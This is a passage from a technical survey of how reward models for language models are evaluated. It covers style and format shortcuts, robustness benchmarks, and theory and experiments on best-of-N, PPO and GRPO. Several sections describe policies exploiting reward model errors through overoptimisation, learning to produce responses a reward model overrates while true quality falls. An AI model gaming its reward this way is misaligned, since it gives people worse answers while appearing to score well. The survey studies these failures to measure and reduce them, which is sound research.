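| Tulu 2.5, trained on Stack Exchange | 13B | 86.7 | 60.3 | 23.7 |
| Tulu 2.5, trained on Chatbot Arena | 13B | 87.0 | 54.2 | 15.5 |
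| SOLAR, trained with DPO | 10.7B | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |

The Skywork model had the highest average of all the models tested, and its 46.6% on hard comparisons is worse than guessing. That doesn't mean it ignores correctness. Converting its three accuracies to log-odds gives 2.1, 1.1 and −0.1, so a richer style on the correct side adds about 1.0 and a richer style on the wrong side subtracts about 1.2. For this model, style counted roughly as much as being right. (The calculation is crude, because it pools four very different domains. On hard comparisons in mathematics the model got only 28.4%, but on harmless prompts that sound dangerous it still got 89.6%.)

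The four Tulu models are the most informative rows because they share a base model and, Liu and colleagues report, were each trained on a sample of 60,000 pairs. Even so, the gap between their easy and hard accuracy ranges from 16 to 72 points. The Chatbot Arena version is barely better than guessing when the styles match, so it seems to have learned mostly style. SOLAR has the opposite bias and is more accurate when the correct answer is the plainer one. How strongly style affects a model's choices, and in which direction, depends heavily on its training data.

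### Rewording that keeps the meaning

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) alters RewardBench's pairs in 28 ways that should not change which response is better. Some alterations follow a template, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of the text or adding the phrase "and true is true" at the end. Others imitate noise in real use, including typos, paraphrases, and text translated into Spanish and back. A third group targets code, mathematics and safety, such as by adding the comment "# bad" after every line of both programs. Most of the changes affect both responses equally, so a small loss of style shouldn't affect their ranking.

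The alterations lowered the accuracy of ten leading reward models, in many cases to below 50%. The more contrived changes usually caused larger drops, but the drops from natural changes were also large. Of the seven scoring models, the one that was most accurate on the original pairs lost first place after 18 of the 28 alterations. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses the same benchmark to compare training methods on Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5.

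Accuracy can drop on altered inputs even when a reward model isn't relying on a shortcut. Some alterations encode the prompt in a cipher, and a model that can't decode it can't use the user's request to judge the responses. One published example even describes a shift of two letters as a shift of thirteen. Deleting a random word can also change the meaning. Typos and paraphrases are fairer tests because they are more likely to preserve it.

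Wu and colleagues also tried a remedy. They trained a model on HelpSteer2's ratings and penalised any difference between its scores for a response and for a paraphrase of it:

$$L = (r - y)^2 + \alpha\,(r - r')^2,$$

where $r$ is the score of the response, $y$ its rating, $r'$ the score of the paraphrase, and $\alpha$ was 10.

| RewardBench section | Standard, original pairs | Standard, altered pairs | With penalty, original pairs | With penalty, altered pairs |
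|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

The penalty helped with alterations quite unlike paraphrasing, and it helped more than adding the paraphrases to the training data did. But it lowered accuracy on the original pairs in every section. A developer choosing between these two models by RewardBench score would therefore pick the one that is less accurate on altered pairs in three of the four sections.

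### The format of RewardBench's mathematics pairs

In all 447 of RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the correct solution puts its final answer in a LaTeX box and the wrong solution puts it under the heading "# Answer", so a model could get every pair right by looking for the box. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats without changing the mathematics, accuracy fell in one case from over 95% to 73%. The scores of correct solutions dropped and those of wrong solutions rose.

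The accuracy of a model that used only the format would have fallen to zero, so 73% shows that the mathematics still mattered a good deal. But the format decided at least a fifth of the pairs. Nobody seems to have repeated the swap with an encoder, so TinyRM's high Reasoning score may be partly due to the box.

Kim and colleagues introduced RewardMATH in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) because RewardBench's human and machine solutions differ in how they set out the steps as well as in correctness. RewardMATH compares one correct solution with nine incorrect ones from a variety of models, and a reward model succeeds only if it gives the correct one the highest score. This makes one writer's quirks much less useful for picking out the correct solution.

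### Pairs on which reward models disagree

Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, let the reward models themselves determine the test pairs. They took 1,000 prompts, rewritten to reduce the chance that a model had trained on them, and collected five responses to each from a pool of 20 language models. They rescaled every reward model's scores to run from 0 to 1. For each two reward models $A$ and $B$, they then selected the ten response pairs with the largest

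$$|d_A - d_B|,$$

where $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the two models' margins. Claude Sonnet 4 decided which response was better. Ten reward models make 45 match-ups, so this took 450 judgements instead of 10,000.

| Reward model | Parameters | Agreement with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, Gemma 2 | 27B | 91.6% |
| QRM, Gemma 2 | 27B | 74.8% |
| Unified-feedback model, Mistral | 7B | 65.3% |
| URM, Llama 3.1 | 8B | 49.9% |
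| ArmoRM, Llama 3 | 8B | 48.3% |
| Skywork-Reward, Llama 3.1 | 8B | 44.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 | 8B | 37.6% |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa (encoder) | 0.4B | 36.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.2 | 3B | 26.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 | 8B | 24.9% |

The model in last place scores 84.1 on RewardBench 2, where the OpenAssistant encoder scores 32.0. The ten percentages average 49.9% because the two models in a pair selected for disagreement nearly always prefer different responses, so when one agrees with the judge the other doesn't. The percentages therefore rank the models against each other on contested pairs, and don't mean that the last model is wrong three times out of four in ordinary use.

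The rescaling may also matter. If one model's scores are widely spread and another's are close together, the selected pairs will mostly be those that the first model scores very differently and the second scores almost equally, which puts the second at a disadvantage. Each model also appears in only 90 of the 450 pairs, which gives a standard error of about 5 points, so the encoder's position just below one Skywork model could be due to chance. However, the ranking changed little over five runs with new prompts and responses.

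The judge, Claude, seems sound, since it matched the majority verdict of three human researchers on 94.5% of the 200 pairs they checked. Luo and colleagues also looked at individual failures and found a shortcut that favors shorter responses, which is less familiar than one that favors longer responses. In one example, two responses to a question about what happens if one lemming jumps off a cliff both explained that lemming mass suicide is a myth. A Skywork model scored the shorter one higher, while the judge chose the fuller one.

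### Varied preferences and paraphrased prompts

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) varies which response counts as best, whereas most benchmarks treat one response as better for everybody. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses that differ in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then wrote four prompts, each best suited to one of the responses. For example, a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery suits a short, formal answer, while a request for something to tell teenagers at a safety workshop suits a long, casual one. Every prompt also comes in two paraphrases.

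A fixed preference for length doesn't help here, because each response is right for one prompt and wrong for the other three. A model that ignored the prompt and always ranked the four responses in the same order would get 50% of pairs and 25% of best-of-four choices right. It would also be perfectly consistent across paraphrases, so the consistency column below is informative only alongside the other two.

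| Model | Pairwise accuracy | Best of four | Same ranking for all three phrasings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 70.0 | 49.2 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3 235B, asked to rank all four | 69.8 | 49.3 | 16.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, asked to rank all four | 67.8 | 46.8 | 10.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, used as a verifier | 66.8 | 43.8 | 34.6 |

None of the 24 configurations picked the intended response even half the time. The same Skywork model scores 78.2 on RewardBench 2, where most items also have four responses. Two models trained with DPO had only 54% and 55% accuracy on pairs but were about as consistent as the Skywork model, which suggests that the prompt had little influence on their rankings.

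The labels are less certain than those in an arithmetic test. Language models wrote the prompts and responses, other language models filtered them, and the researchers inspected a fifth of the instances by hand. A person might not always pick the intended response, so the highest achievable accuracy is probably below 100%.

### Causal decomposition

If shortcuts come from features unrelated to the prompt, one remedy is to make the reward model rely more on the prompt. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, treat a response as the product of two independent causes, the intention behind the prompt and everything else, such as length or flattery. They trained a linear model to reconstruct a vector for the prompt from a representation of the response alone, using four responses to each prompt. The features shared by all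 four mostly reflect the prompt, while their differences in style tend to cancel out.

The reconstruction error $s$ is low when a response fits its prompt. Lu and colleagues add it to the Bradley–Terry loss:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(d + k\,(s_c - s_r)\big),$$

with $d$ for the margin, $s_c$ and $s_r$ for the errors of the chosen and rejected responses, and $k$ for the strength of the effect. When the chosen response fits the prompt better, the added term is negative and the model needs a larger margin to reach the same loss. This works much like the shifted loss from Llama 2, except that relevance sets the shift instead of an annotator's strength of preference.

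With Gemma 2 9B as the backbone, average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.2% to 86.8% when every pair counted equally. The gain was 2.3 points under the official average, which weights each section equally. On both averages, a rival method that adds artificial training pairs scored within about a point of this one. Accuracy on the safety section fell from 89.7% to 88.2%, and by 4 points with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma. This drop follows from the method, since a refusal reveals little about what the user asked for. The researchers had already switched off the method's extra term for the most extreme pairs.

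A test with rewritten answers addresses shortcuts more directly. Lu and colleagues had a language model lengthen each good answer, then shorten the result without changing its content. In comparisons of the two versions, the ordinary reward model scored 24.6% and the new one 48.0%. A model with no length preference would score 50% whichever version counts as correct, so the new model's preference had almost disappeared. When both answers were long but one drifted off topic, the ordinary model scored 50.0% and the new one 64.2%. Reconstruction error alone doesn't distinguish chosen responses from rejected ones (48.7%), so it can supplement the preference labels but not replace them.

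### Probing separate preference dimensions

Huo and colleagues test a reward model without comparing responses. They freeze the model, take the vector at the end token and train a linear classifier on it to predict a label for the response. The six labels are harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. If the classifier succeeds, the vector contains information about the label.

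No reward model ranked high on all six, and a single accuracy figure would not show how a model's results differ across them. In the version with two possible labels, the 13-billion-parameter UltraRM got 90.9% on coherence and 54.5% on harmlessness, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama model got 69.9% and 90.9%.

Some of the high figures are suspect, however. Several unrelated models have exactly 90.9% on complexity, and several have exactly 82.2% on verbosity. This would happen if the classifiers had learned to give the most common label every time, which is likely because about 87% of the training examples for complexity have the same label. Even with reliable figures, the method can show only that a model's vector contains information about verbosity. It can't show whether the score depends on that information, as it must for a shortcut to matter.

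### Encoders, model size and type

The OpenAssistant DeBERTa in Luo and colleagues' test is the only encoder known to have been used in any of these experiments. Liu and colleagues tested 36 reward models and Wu and colleagues tested ten, all decoders. Zhou and Li's 24 configurations, Lu and colleagues' Gemma models and the reward models in Huo and colleagues' main results were also decoders. Results from one old encoder, trained on four small datasets, can't show whether encoders in general are more or less prone to shortcuts than decoders.

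RewardBench's Chat Hard scores also leave it unclear whether encoders are easier to mislead than decoders. Polished answers to the wrong question evidently misled the OpenAssistant encoder, but PairRM, another encoder, scored much higher than some of the weaker decoders.

Size doesn't predict robustness well either. Wu and colleagues found similar drops in models from 3 to 70 billion parameters. On RM-Bench, the average accuracy of the Tulu model trained on a mixture of preferences rose from 59.2% to 63.0% when it grew from 13 to 70 billion parameters, but the gap between easy and hard comparisons was similar at both sizes (23.5 and 22.1 points). In the version trained on UltraFeedback, average accuracy rose by 15 points and the gap more than doubled. Luo and colleagues suggest that scale helps, since two 27-billion-parameter models lead their ranking, but both are built on Gemma 2, so the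 base model could explain their lead.

Studies disagree on whether ordinary reward models are more accurate than models trained with DPO, which can serve as reward models by scoring a response by how much training raised its probability. Liu and colleagues found that DPO models beat ordinary reward models trained on the same data by 2 to 5 points on RM-Bench. In Zhou and Li's test, the ordinary Tulu 3 reward model beat its DPO counterpart by 7 points.

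### The case for standard benchmarks

All these tests contain pairs that someone built or selected to cause trouble, and such pairs may be rare in use. Luo and colleagues' ten pairs per match-up are the most extreme of 10,000. Few users encode their prompts in a cipher. In ordinary traffic the better response often has the richer style too, and a model that leans on style then loses less than RM-Bench suggests. Suppose the better response has the richer style in 60% of pairs, the same style in 20% and the plainer style in 20%. The Skywork model from RM-Bench would get

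$$0.6 \times 89.0 + 0.2 \times 74.7 + 0.2 \times 46.6 = 77.7\%$$

of them right, and a conventional test set with that mix would report its accuracy on this traffic correctly.

A shortcut can also correlate with something people want. Longer answers often contain more information, and many readers like headings and lists. In the lemming example, a model that favoured longer answers would have agreed with the judge. Penalising every preference for length would make a reward model worse for users who prefer detail.

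This defence covers only some of the failures. Nobody benefits when a few extra words make a false statement about physics score higher than a true one, and a preference for detail does not explain why putting the same typos in both responses would change which one the reward model scores higher. The argument from rarity also assumes that the mix of pairs stays the same, but the mix changes when a developer trains a policy on the scores and the policy learns to write the kind of response that the reward model overrates.

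## What theory says accuracy leaves out

Suppose a policy writes four responses to a prompt, with true quality 0, 1, 2 and 3. In ranking them, one reward model swaps only the bottom two, and another swaps only the top two. Each orders five of the six pairs correctly, so both are 83% accurate. Best-of-four sampling returns the response of quality 3 with the first model and the response of quality 2 with the second.

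The table gives the average quality of the selected response when the N candidates are a random draw from these four.

| N | Bottom two swapped | Top two swapped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 2.17 | 2.17 |
| 3 | 2.75 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 2.00 |

At N = 2 the models do equally well, because best-of-two is a single pairwise comparison and each model's one error lowers true quality by the same amount. With more candidates, only mistakes near the top of the ranking matter. The second model does worse with four candidates than with three. This is a small example of overoptimisation, in which stronger selection for the score lowers true quality.

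The same thing happens in training. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses the policy that best balances the reward model's score against the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy. That policy gives each response its original probability times a factor proportional to $e^{r/\lambda}$, where $r$ is the score and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty, so high scores count for far more than low ones. The analysis assumes that true quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and that the score depends only on quality. Average quality is then also the win rate against the starting policy.

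A reward model that reverses only the order of the better half of responses has 75% accuracy, and so does one that reverses only the worse half. With $\lambda = 0.1$, Zhang and colleagues' formula gives a win rate of 60% for the first and 90% for the second, the same as for a perfect model. A model that orders the top tenth correctly but reverses the order of everything below it has only 19% accuracy, yet with $\lambda = 0.02$ the trained policy wins 97% of the time, against 98% with a perfect model. No real reward model's errors are this regular, but the examples show how little the formula depends on most of the pairs used to compute accuracy.

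### When accuracy is enough

Accuracy is fully informative if errors are spread evenly in a particular way. Suppose that, among a policy's responses to a prompt, score and true quality are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$. For two such responses, the difference in score and the difference in quality are also jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, and the model orders the pair correctly when the two differences have the same sign. A standard result for normal variables gives the probability of this:

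$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}.$$

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, use a version of this model in which the score is true quality plus independent normal noise. They solve it numerically, but the formula above also applies to this case.

The gain from best-of-N follows from the regression line. A response whose score is $s$ standard deviations above average has an expected quality $\rho s$ standard deviations above average. If $e_N$ is the expected maximum of N independent standard normal draws, the expected gain is therefore

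$$\text{gain} = \rho\, e_N.$$

*Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics* (2020) states the general lemma, which comes from older work in statistics. The table gives the gains in standard deviations of true quality.

| Correlation $\rho$ | Accuracy | Gain, N = 4 | Gain, N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66.7% | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| 0.7 | 74.7% | 0.72 | 1.24 |
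| 0.8 | 79.5% | 0.82 | 1.41 |
| 0.9 | 85.6% | 0.93 | 1.59 |
| 0.95 | 89.9% | 0.98 | 1.68 |
| 1 | 100% | 1.03 | 1.77 |

In this model, two reward models with the same accuracy give the same gain at every N, and a more accurate one is always better. But the returns diminish, since a reward model with 67% accuracy already gives half of the possible gain, and going from 90% to 100% adds only the last 5%.

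The formula uses accuracy on random pairs of the policy's own responses, judged by true quality. Benchmark accuracy can be much higher if the chosen responses are clearly better than the rejected ones, or lower if the labels are noisy, so a developer can't use the table by looking up a RewardBench score.

Even in the normal model, scores become less informative among the highest-scoring responses. With $\rho = 0.8$ overall, the correlation between score and quality is about 0.48 within the top-scoring tenth of responses and 0.38 within the top hundredth. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves that this correlation falls to zero as the fraction shrinks, but extremely slowly. The decline does no harm by itself, because the expected quality of the highest-scoring of N responses keeps rising with N. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) calls this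 case "benign" and extends the result to errors correlated with true quality.

### When errors are not normal

If the noise in a reward model's score is independent and normal, expected true quality cannot fall as the score rises. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) makes this point but reports experiments in which true quality did fall, so at least one of the assumptions was wrong.

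Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work out which departures cause trouble for best-of-N. Rank the policy's possible responses by score, let $u$ be the share that a response outscores, and let $Q(u)$ be the average true quality at that rank. The expected quality of the best-of-N winner is

$$V_N = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du.$$

As N grows, the weight $N u^{N-1}$ concentrates near $u = 1$. With N = 16, the winner comes from the top-scoring tenth 81% of the time, and with N = 64 it comes from the top hundredth 47% of the time. Adding candidates never lowers $V_N$ if $Q$ never falls, but $V_N$ may eventually fall if $Q$ falls near the top.

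Whether $Q$ starts to fall depends on how common very large errors are. The table gives Gui and colleagues' results for true quality with a fixed minimum and maximum.

| Errors | Result as N grows |
|---|---|
| Normal | Quality keeps rising towards the maximum |
| Laplace (large errors more common) | Quality rises, then levels off below the maximum |
| Heavy-tailed, such as Student's t | Quality eventually returns to that of a random response |
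| Normal, but most variable for bad responses | Quality can fall below that of a random response |

With heavy-tailed errors, an extreme score is almost always due to an extreme error, so it is a very weak indicator of quality. The problem in the last row can occur without an unusual distribution. If scores are unreliable mainly for bad responses, the highest score in a large sample will probably belong to a bad response whose score was raised by error. This seems plausible for language models, since responses can be bad in many odd ways and training pairs cover few of them.

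Gui and colleagues simulated these cases with up to 512 candidates. In one simulation of the last kind, best-of-N eventually lowered quality even though the reward model was 82.8% accurate. In the normal model, that accuracy would give 86% of the possible gain at any N. For the clearly heavy-tailed errors, a higher correlation between score and quality made the decline later and smaller but did not prevent it.

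On real data, the failures were rare. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on the public responses from Frick and colleagues' benchmark, which has 32 responses per prompt on five tasks. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of responses was no worse than average. All six exceptions were on a coding test. With Eurus-RM-7B, for example, the share of correct programs peaked at N = 2 and was 5.9 points lower at N = 32. With three others, including a 340-billion-parameter model, selection lowered that share from the start.

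The same data also support accuracy as a measure. When Gui and colleagues tried to predict where a limit on N would help, quality among the top-scoring responses gave a ROC-AUC of 0.983 and plain ranking accuracy gave 0.972, a difference well within the error. So the failing models in this set were mostly inaccurate, although the simulations prove that an accurate reward model can fail. However, a limit helped in only nine of the 130 cases, and a problem that appears at N = 500 can't be seen in a pool of 32 responses.

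Wen and colleagues found clearer departures from the normal model. They trained ten reward models on Llama 3 8B, each with a different share of labels flipped, and used each in turn as the measure of true quality while the others selected responses in best-of-N. Accuracy and results were positively correlated, but with outliers beyond what the normal model allows. Under strong selection, true quality hardly fell when one model was the measure, but when another was, it fell for nearly all the remaining models, including some with similar accuracy. The test is artificial because the errors come from random label flips rather than from shortcuts such as length.

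Overoptimisation can happen without random noise. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats the available policies as points in a many-sided solid, with the learned reward and the true reward each increasing in a fixed direction. If the angle between the two directions is below 90 degrees, moving straight towards higher learned reward also raises true reward. When training reaches a face of the solid, it can only continue along that face, which may lower true reward. This can happen only if the angle between the two reward directions is larger than the angle between the learned reward's direction and the perpendicular to the face. True reward can therefore rise early in training and fall later, even if the relation between the learned and true rewards never changes.

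### Score variance and the speed of training

The discussion above concerns where optimisation ends up. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines how quickly it gets there. The paper's key quantity is reward variance, the variance of the reward model's scores across a particular policy's responses to a prompt. Reward variance depends on the distances between the scores, whereas accuracy depends on their order.

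A policy with only two possible responses shows the mechanism. It writes the better one with probability $p$, and the reward model scores that response higher by $\Delta$. Policies choose between responses through a softmax, so the setting that training adjusts is the log-odds of the better response. The slope of the expected reward with respect to the log-odds, and the reward variance, are

$$\text{slope} = p(1-p)\,\Delta, \qquad \text{variance} = p(1-p)\,\Delta^2.$$

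| $p$ | $\Delta$ | Variance | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.000025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |

The reward model has perfect accuracy in every row. In the second row it gives the responses nearly equal rewards, so the objective is almost flat and each training step changes little. The third row uses the same reward model as the first, which separates the responses well. Only the policy differs, and it hardly ever writes the better response.

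Razin and colleagues prove a general version for language models. Let $t$ be the training time needed to raise the expected reward on a prompt by a given amount. Then

$$t \;\ge\; \frac{C}{(\text{average reward variance at the start})^{1/3}},$$

where $C$ depends on the desired increase, the penalty, the maximum length of a response and the network. The bound applies to the true reward as well as to the learned one. A small slope at the start would not be enough to prove it, since the policy might soon reach steeper ground. The proof shows that low variance also makes the higher derivatives small, so the slope can't grow quickly.

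The cube root makes the guarantee fairly weak, because a thousandfold drop in variance raises the minimum time only tenfold. The theorem also assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps, but real training estimates gradients from samples.

A second theorem concerns a simplified policy that has a separate adjustable number for each response. For any starting policy of this kind, there is a perfectly accurate reward model with which training takes arbitrarily long, and an almost completely inaccurate one with which training is much faster. The accurate model ranks all responses correctly but gives them nearly the same score. The inaccurate one gives one excellent response a high score and ranks the others wrongly, so the policy learns to write the excellent response. The theorem shows that such models exist, not that they are common, and Razin and colleagues stress that accurate models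 aren't inherently bad for training.

The third theorem shows that no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy. For example, two reward models might each give a high score to a different excellent response. A policy that already sometimes writes the first response will learn quickly from the first model and hardly at all from the second. For another policy, the reverse is true.

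Best-of-N does not have this problem because it uses only the order of the scores. Razin and colleagues also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is therefore always optimal for best-of-N.

### Experiments on reward variance

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used the reward model ArmoRM in place of the true reward and Pythia-2.8B as the policy. They trained five reward models on preference pairs labelled by ArmoRM, varying the share of prompts whose responses came from the policy rather than from UltraFeedback. They made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. They then put all the models' scores on a common scale.

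| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The policy's true reward rose much more slowly with the compressed model than with less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes over the prompts, one of the trained models even produced a higher true reward than ArmoRM, which defined the true reward. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the trained models than under ArmoRM, and sometimes fell. At the same true reward, policies trained with accurate models had drifted less from the starting policy.

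After one pass, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the increase in the reward used for training and 0.83 with the increase in true reward. The average of variance and accuracy correlated more strongly with the increase in true reward, at 0.94. These figures come from very few reward models, one of which was built to combine perfect accuracy with low variance. Among the five ordinary models, variance and accuracy on the policy's own responses rise together, so comparing those five can't show which of the two caused the larger increases in reward. Testing on other models' responses can be misleading, since the model with the highest accuracy on UltraFeedback had the lowest variance and the lowest accuracy on the policy's own responses.

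A second experiment used four public reward models, with RewardBench scores from 65.4 to 90.9, to train several Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies. The best reward model differed from policy to policy, as the third theorem predicts. The model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest reward variance for every policy. Training with it produced the largest increase in the reward it assigned, but not the largest increase in true reward. High variance only speeds up training, and when the reward model is inaccurate, the policy moves quickly in a poor direction.

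### Whether normalising the rewards helps

Razin and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that scaling up the scores to increase their variance didn't change the trends. Multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the variance by 100, but when the original variance is low, the gradient estimated from a handful of responses is mostly noise, and scaling amplifies the noise as much as the signal. Putting all the reward models on a common scale didn't remove the differences either, because one constant per model can't correct for prompts on which the scores are close together.

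Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used alternative to PPO, normalises each prompt separately. It samples a group of responses, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. In the two-response example, dividing by the standard deviation changes the slope from $p(1-p)\Delta$ to

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,\Delta}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,\Delta} = \sqrt{p(1-p)}.$$

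The gap $\Delta$ has disappeared, so the first two rows of the earlier table now have the same slope, 0.5. In this idealised case, GRPO completely solves the problem of compressed scores. The third row improves to 0.10, which is still only a fifth of the others. In practice it does worse, because 92% of groups of eight responses from this policy contain no example of the better response.

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) treats the division as an adaptive step size, with larger steps where the rewards vary less. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) treats it as a change of objective. For answers that are either right or wrong, GRPO maximises a rescaled probability of a right answer. Both descriptions fit the example, where the division changes the slope from that of $p$ to that of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$.

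However, GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards can amplify noise. If a reward model gives eight equally good responses scores between 0.499 and 0.501, GRPO scales these meaningless differences up to the same size as real ones on another prompt. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the minimum error of GRPO's gradient estimate is inversely proportional to the reward variance, other things being equal. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), leaving out the division improved both the quality and the variety of the policy's responses when the rewards came from a Bradley–Terry reward model. Leaving it out made little difference when the rewards were sparse but free of noise.

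*MMR1* (2025) argues that higher reward variance still guarantees faster progress under GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards only rescales the constants in the proof. That argument can't be complete, because the division also cancels the scale of the rewards. If all the rewards for a prompt shrink by a factor of 10, their variance falls by a factor of 100, but GRPO's update stays practically the same. After normalisation, progress depends on how large the real differences between responses are compared with the reward model's errors, and on whether the policy writes any good responses to compare. Razin and colleagues state that their conclusions also held with GRPO, which would make sense if low variance often goes with a low signal-to-noise ratio.

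### Bounds on regret

A developer might hope that a sufficiently accurate reward model at least rules out a very bad policy. Regret measures how far a policy falls short of the best alternative:

$$\text{regret} = (\text{true reward of the best policy}) - (\text{true reward of the trained policy}).$$

Fluri and colleagues (2024) warn in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a reward model with a small error on its training data can still produce a policy with high regret. This can happen because the model's average error depends on the responses in its data, and optimisation changes which responses appear.

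Suppose a reward model is perfect except for one terrible response, which it scores above everything else. If the starting policy writes that response once in 1,000 times, only 0.2% of random pairs include it, so accuracy is 99.8%. Best-of-16 returns it 1.6% of the time, and best-of-1,000 returns it 63% of the time. A policy trained without a KL penalty would learn to write nothing else. A KL penalty with coefficient $\lambda$ limits the damage, but if the response scores about $7\lambda$ above the rest, the best policy under that penalty still writes it roughly half the time.

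For best-of-N, the damage can at least be bounded in terms of accuracy. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, define the pairwise error $\varepsilon$ as the share of pairs of the policy's own responses that the reward model orders wrongly, with ties counting half. Without ties, this is one minus accuracy. They measure regret by win rate, the chance of beating a random response from the original policy, and compare best-of-N with any other policy the developer might wish to match. Up to a constant factor,

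$$\text{win-rate regret} \;\lesssim\; N \varepsilon \log(1/\varepsilon) + \mathcal{E}_M, \qquad M = \frac{N}{\log(1/\varepsilon)}.$$

The first term accounts for the reward model's errors. Best-of-N returns a response at most N times as often as the original policy generates it, so it multiplies the influence of a rare error by at most N. The terrible response above comes close to this limit. The second term accounts for sampling too few responses. $\mathcal{E}_M$ is the part of the target policy's probability that exceeds M times the original policy's, and it shrinks as N grows. If the target policy picks at random from the best sixteenth of the original policy's responses, $\mathcal{E}_M$ is zero once M reaches 16.

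More candidates therefore help at first but can later hurt. Sriraman and Block also prove that no other way of selecting from samples has a much better guarantee, so best-of-N with a well-chosen N is close to optimal. An earlier analysis found best-of-N suboptimal, but it measured regret by expected true reward and the reward model's error by squared differences.

The choice of win rate matters because a low pairwise error doesn't guarantee low regret in expected true reward. The few misordered pairs may be the ones with very large differences in quality. A fluent answer with a dangerous medical error counts as one lost comparison, the same as an answer that is slightly too long.

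The bound is also of little use for actual reward models. Win rates can't differ by more than 1, so the bound is informative only when its right-hand side is below 1. At N = 16, ignoring the unknown constant and the second term, this requires an accuracy of about 98.5%. The reward models that Razin and colleagues trained had accuracies of 59% to 66% on their policy's responses. Best-of-16 often works with such models because their errors are less harmful than the worst case and closer to what the normal model assumes.

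Sriraman and Block suggest a small change that stops extra samples from doing harm. The developer picks at random from the top-scoring $1/M$ of responses instead of returning the single top-scoring one. With 64 candidates and $M = 16$, the pick is from the top four. The loss from errors is then at most about $M\varepsilon$, however many candidates there are. The developer still has to choose $M$, which is no easier than choosing $N$, and they expect ordinary best-of-N to remain more common.

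## Experiments that use reward models to select or train responses

In theory, an accurate reward model can produce a worse policy than an inaccurate one. To find out how often this happens, researchers use each of several reward models to select responses or train a policy, then check whether the more accurate models gave better results. Human judgements of the results are expensive, so many studies treat the scores of another reward model, called the gold reward model, as the truth.

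### Best-of-N and PPO judged by a gold reward model

In 2024, Wen and colleagues tested their ten Llama 3 reward models this way, with PPO as well as best-of-N, taking each in turn as the gold model. The researchers measured accuracy on RewardBench's pairs and ran the optimisation on its prompts. If $J$ is the average gold score, the outcome for a policy $\pi$ is the share of the possible gain that it achieved,

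$$\frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $\pi^*$ is the policy that results from optimising the gold score itself.

The rank correlation between accuracy and this outcome was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Wen and colleagues also measured how well a developer would do by picking the most accurate reward model. They ranked the nine resulting policies and averaged one divided by the rank of the policy from that model, which gives 1 if the pick is always best and 0.5 if it is always second. The average was 0.63 for best-of-N and 0.52 for PPO, compared with 0.31 for a random pick. Choosing by accuracy is therefore better than choosing at random, but it often misses the best model.

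Using more responses per prompt made accuracy a slightly better predictor of the outcome. With five responses instead of two, the correlation rose from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. These gains are no larger than the variation between test sets. The extra responses also require more labelling, and for the same number of pairwise judgements, they helped with best-of-N but not noticeably with PPO. Calibration error barely predicted the outcome, with correlations of 0.17 for best-of-N and 0.06 for PPO.

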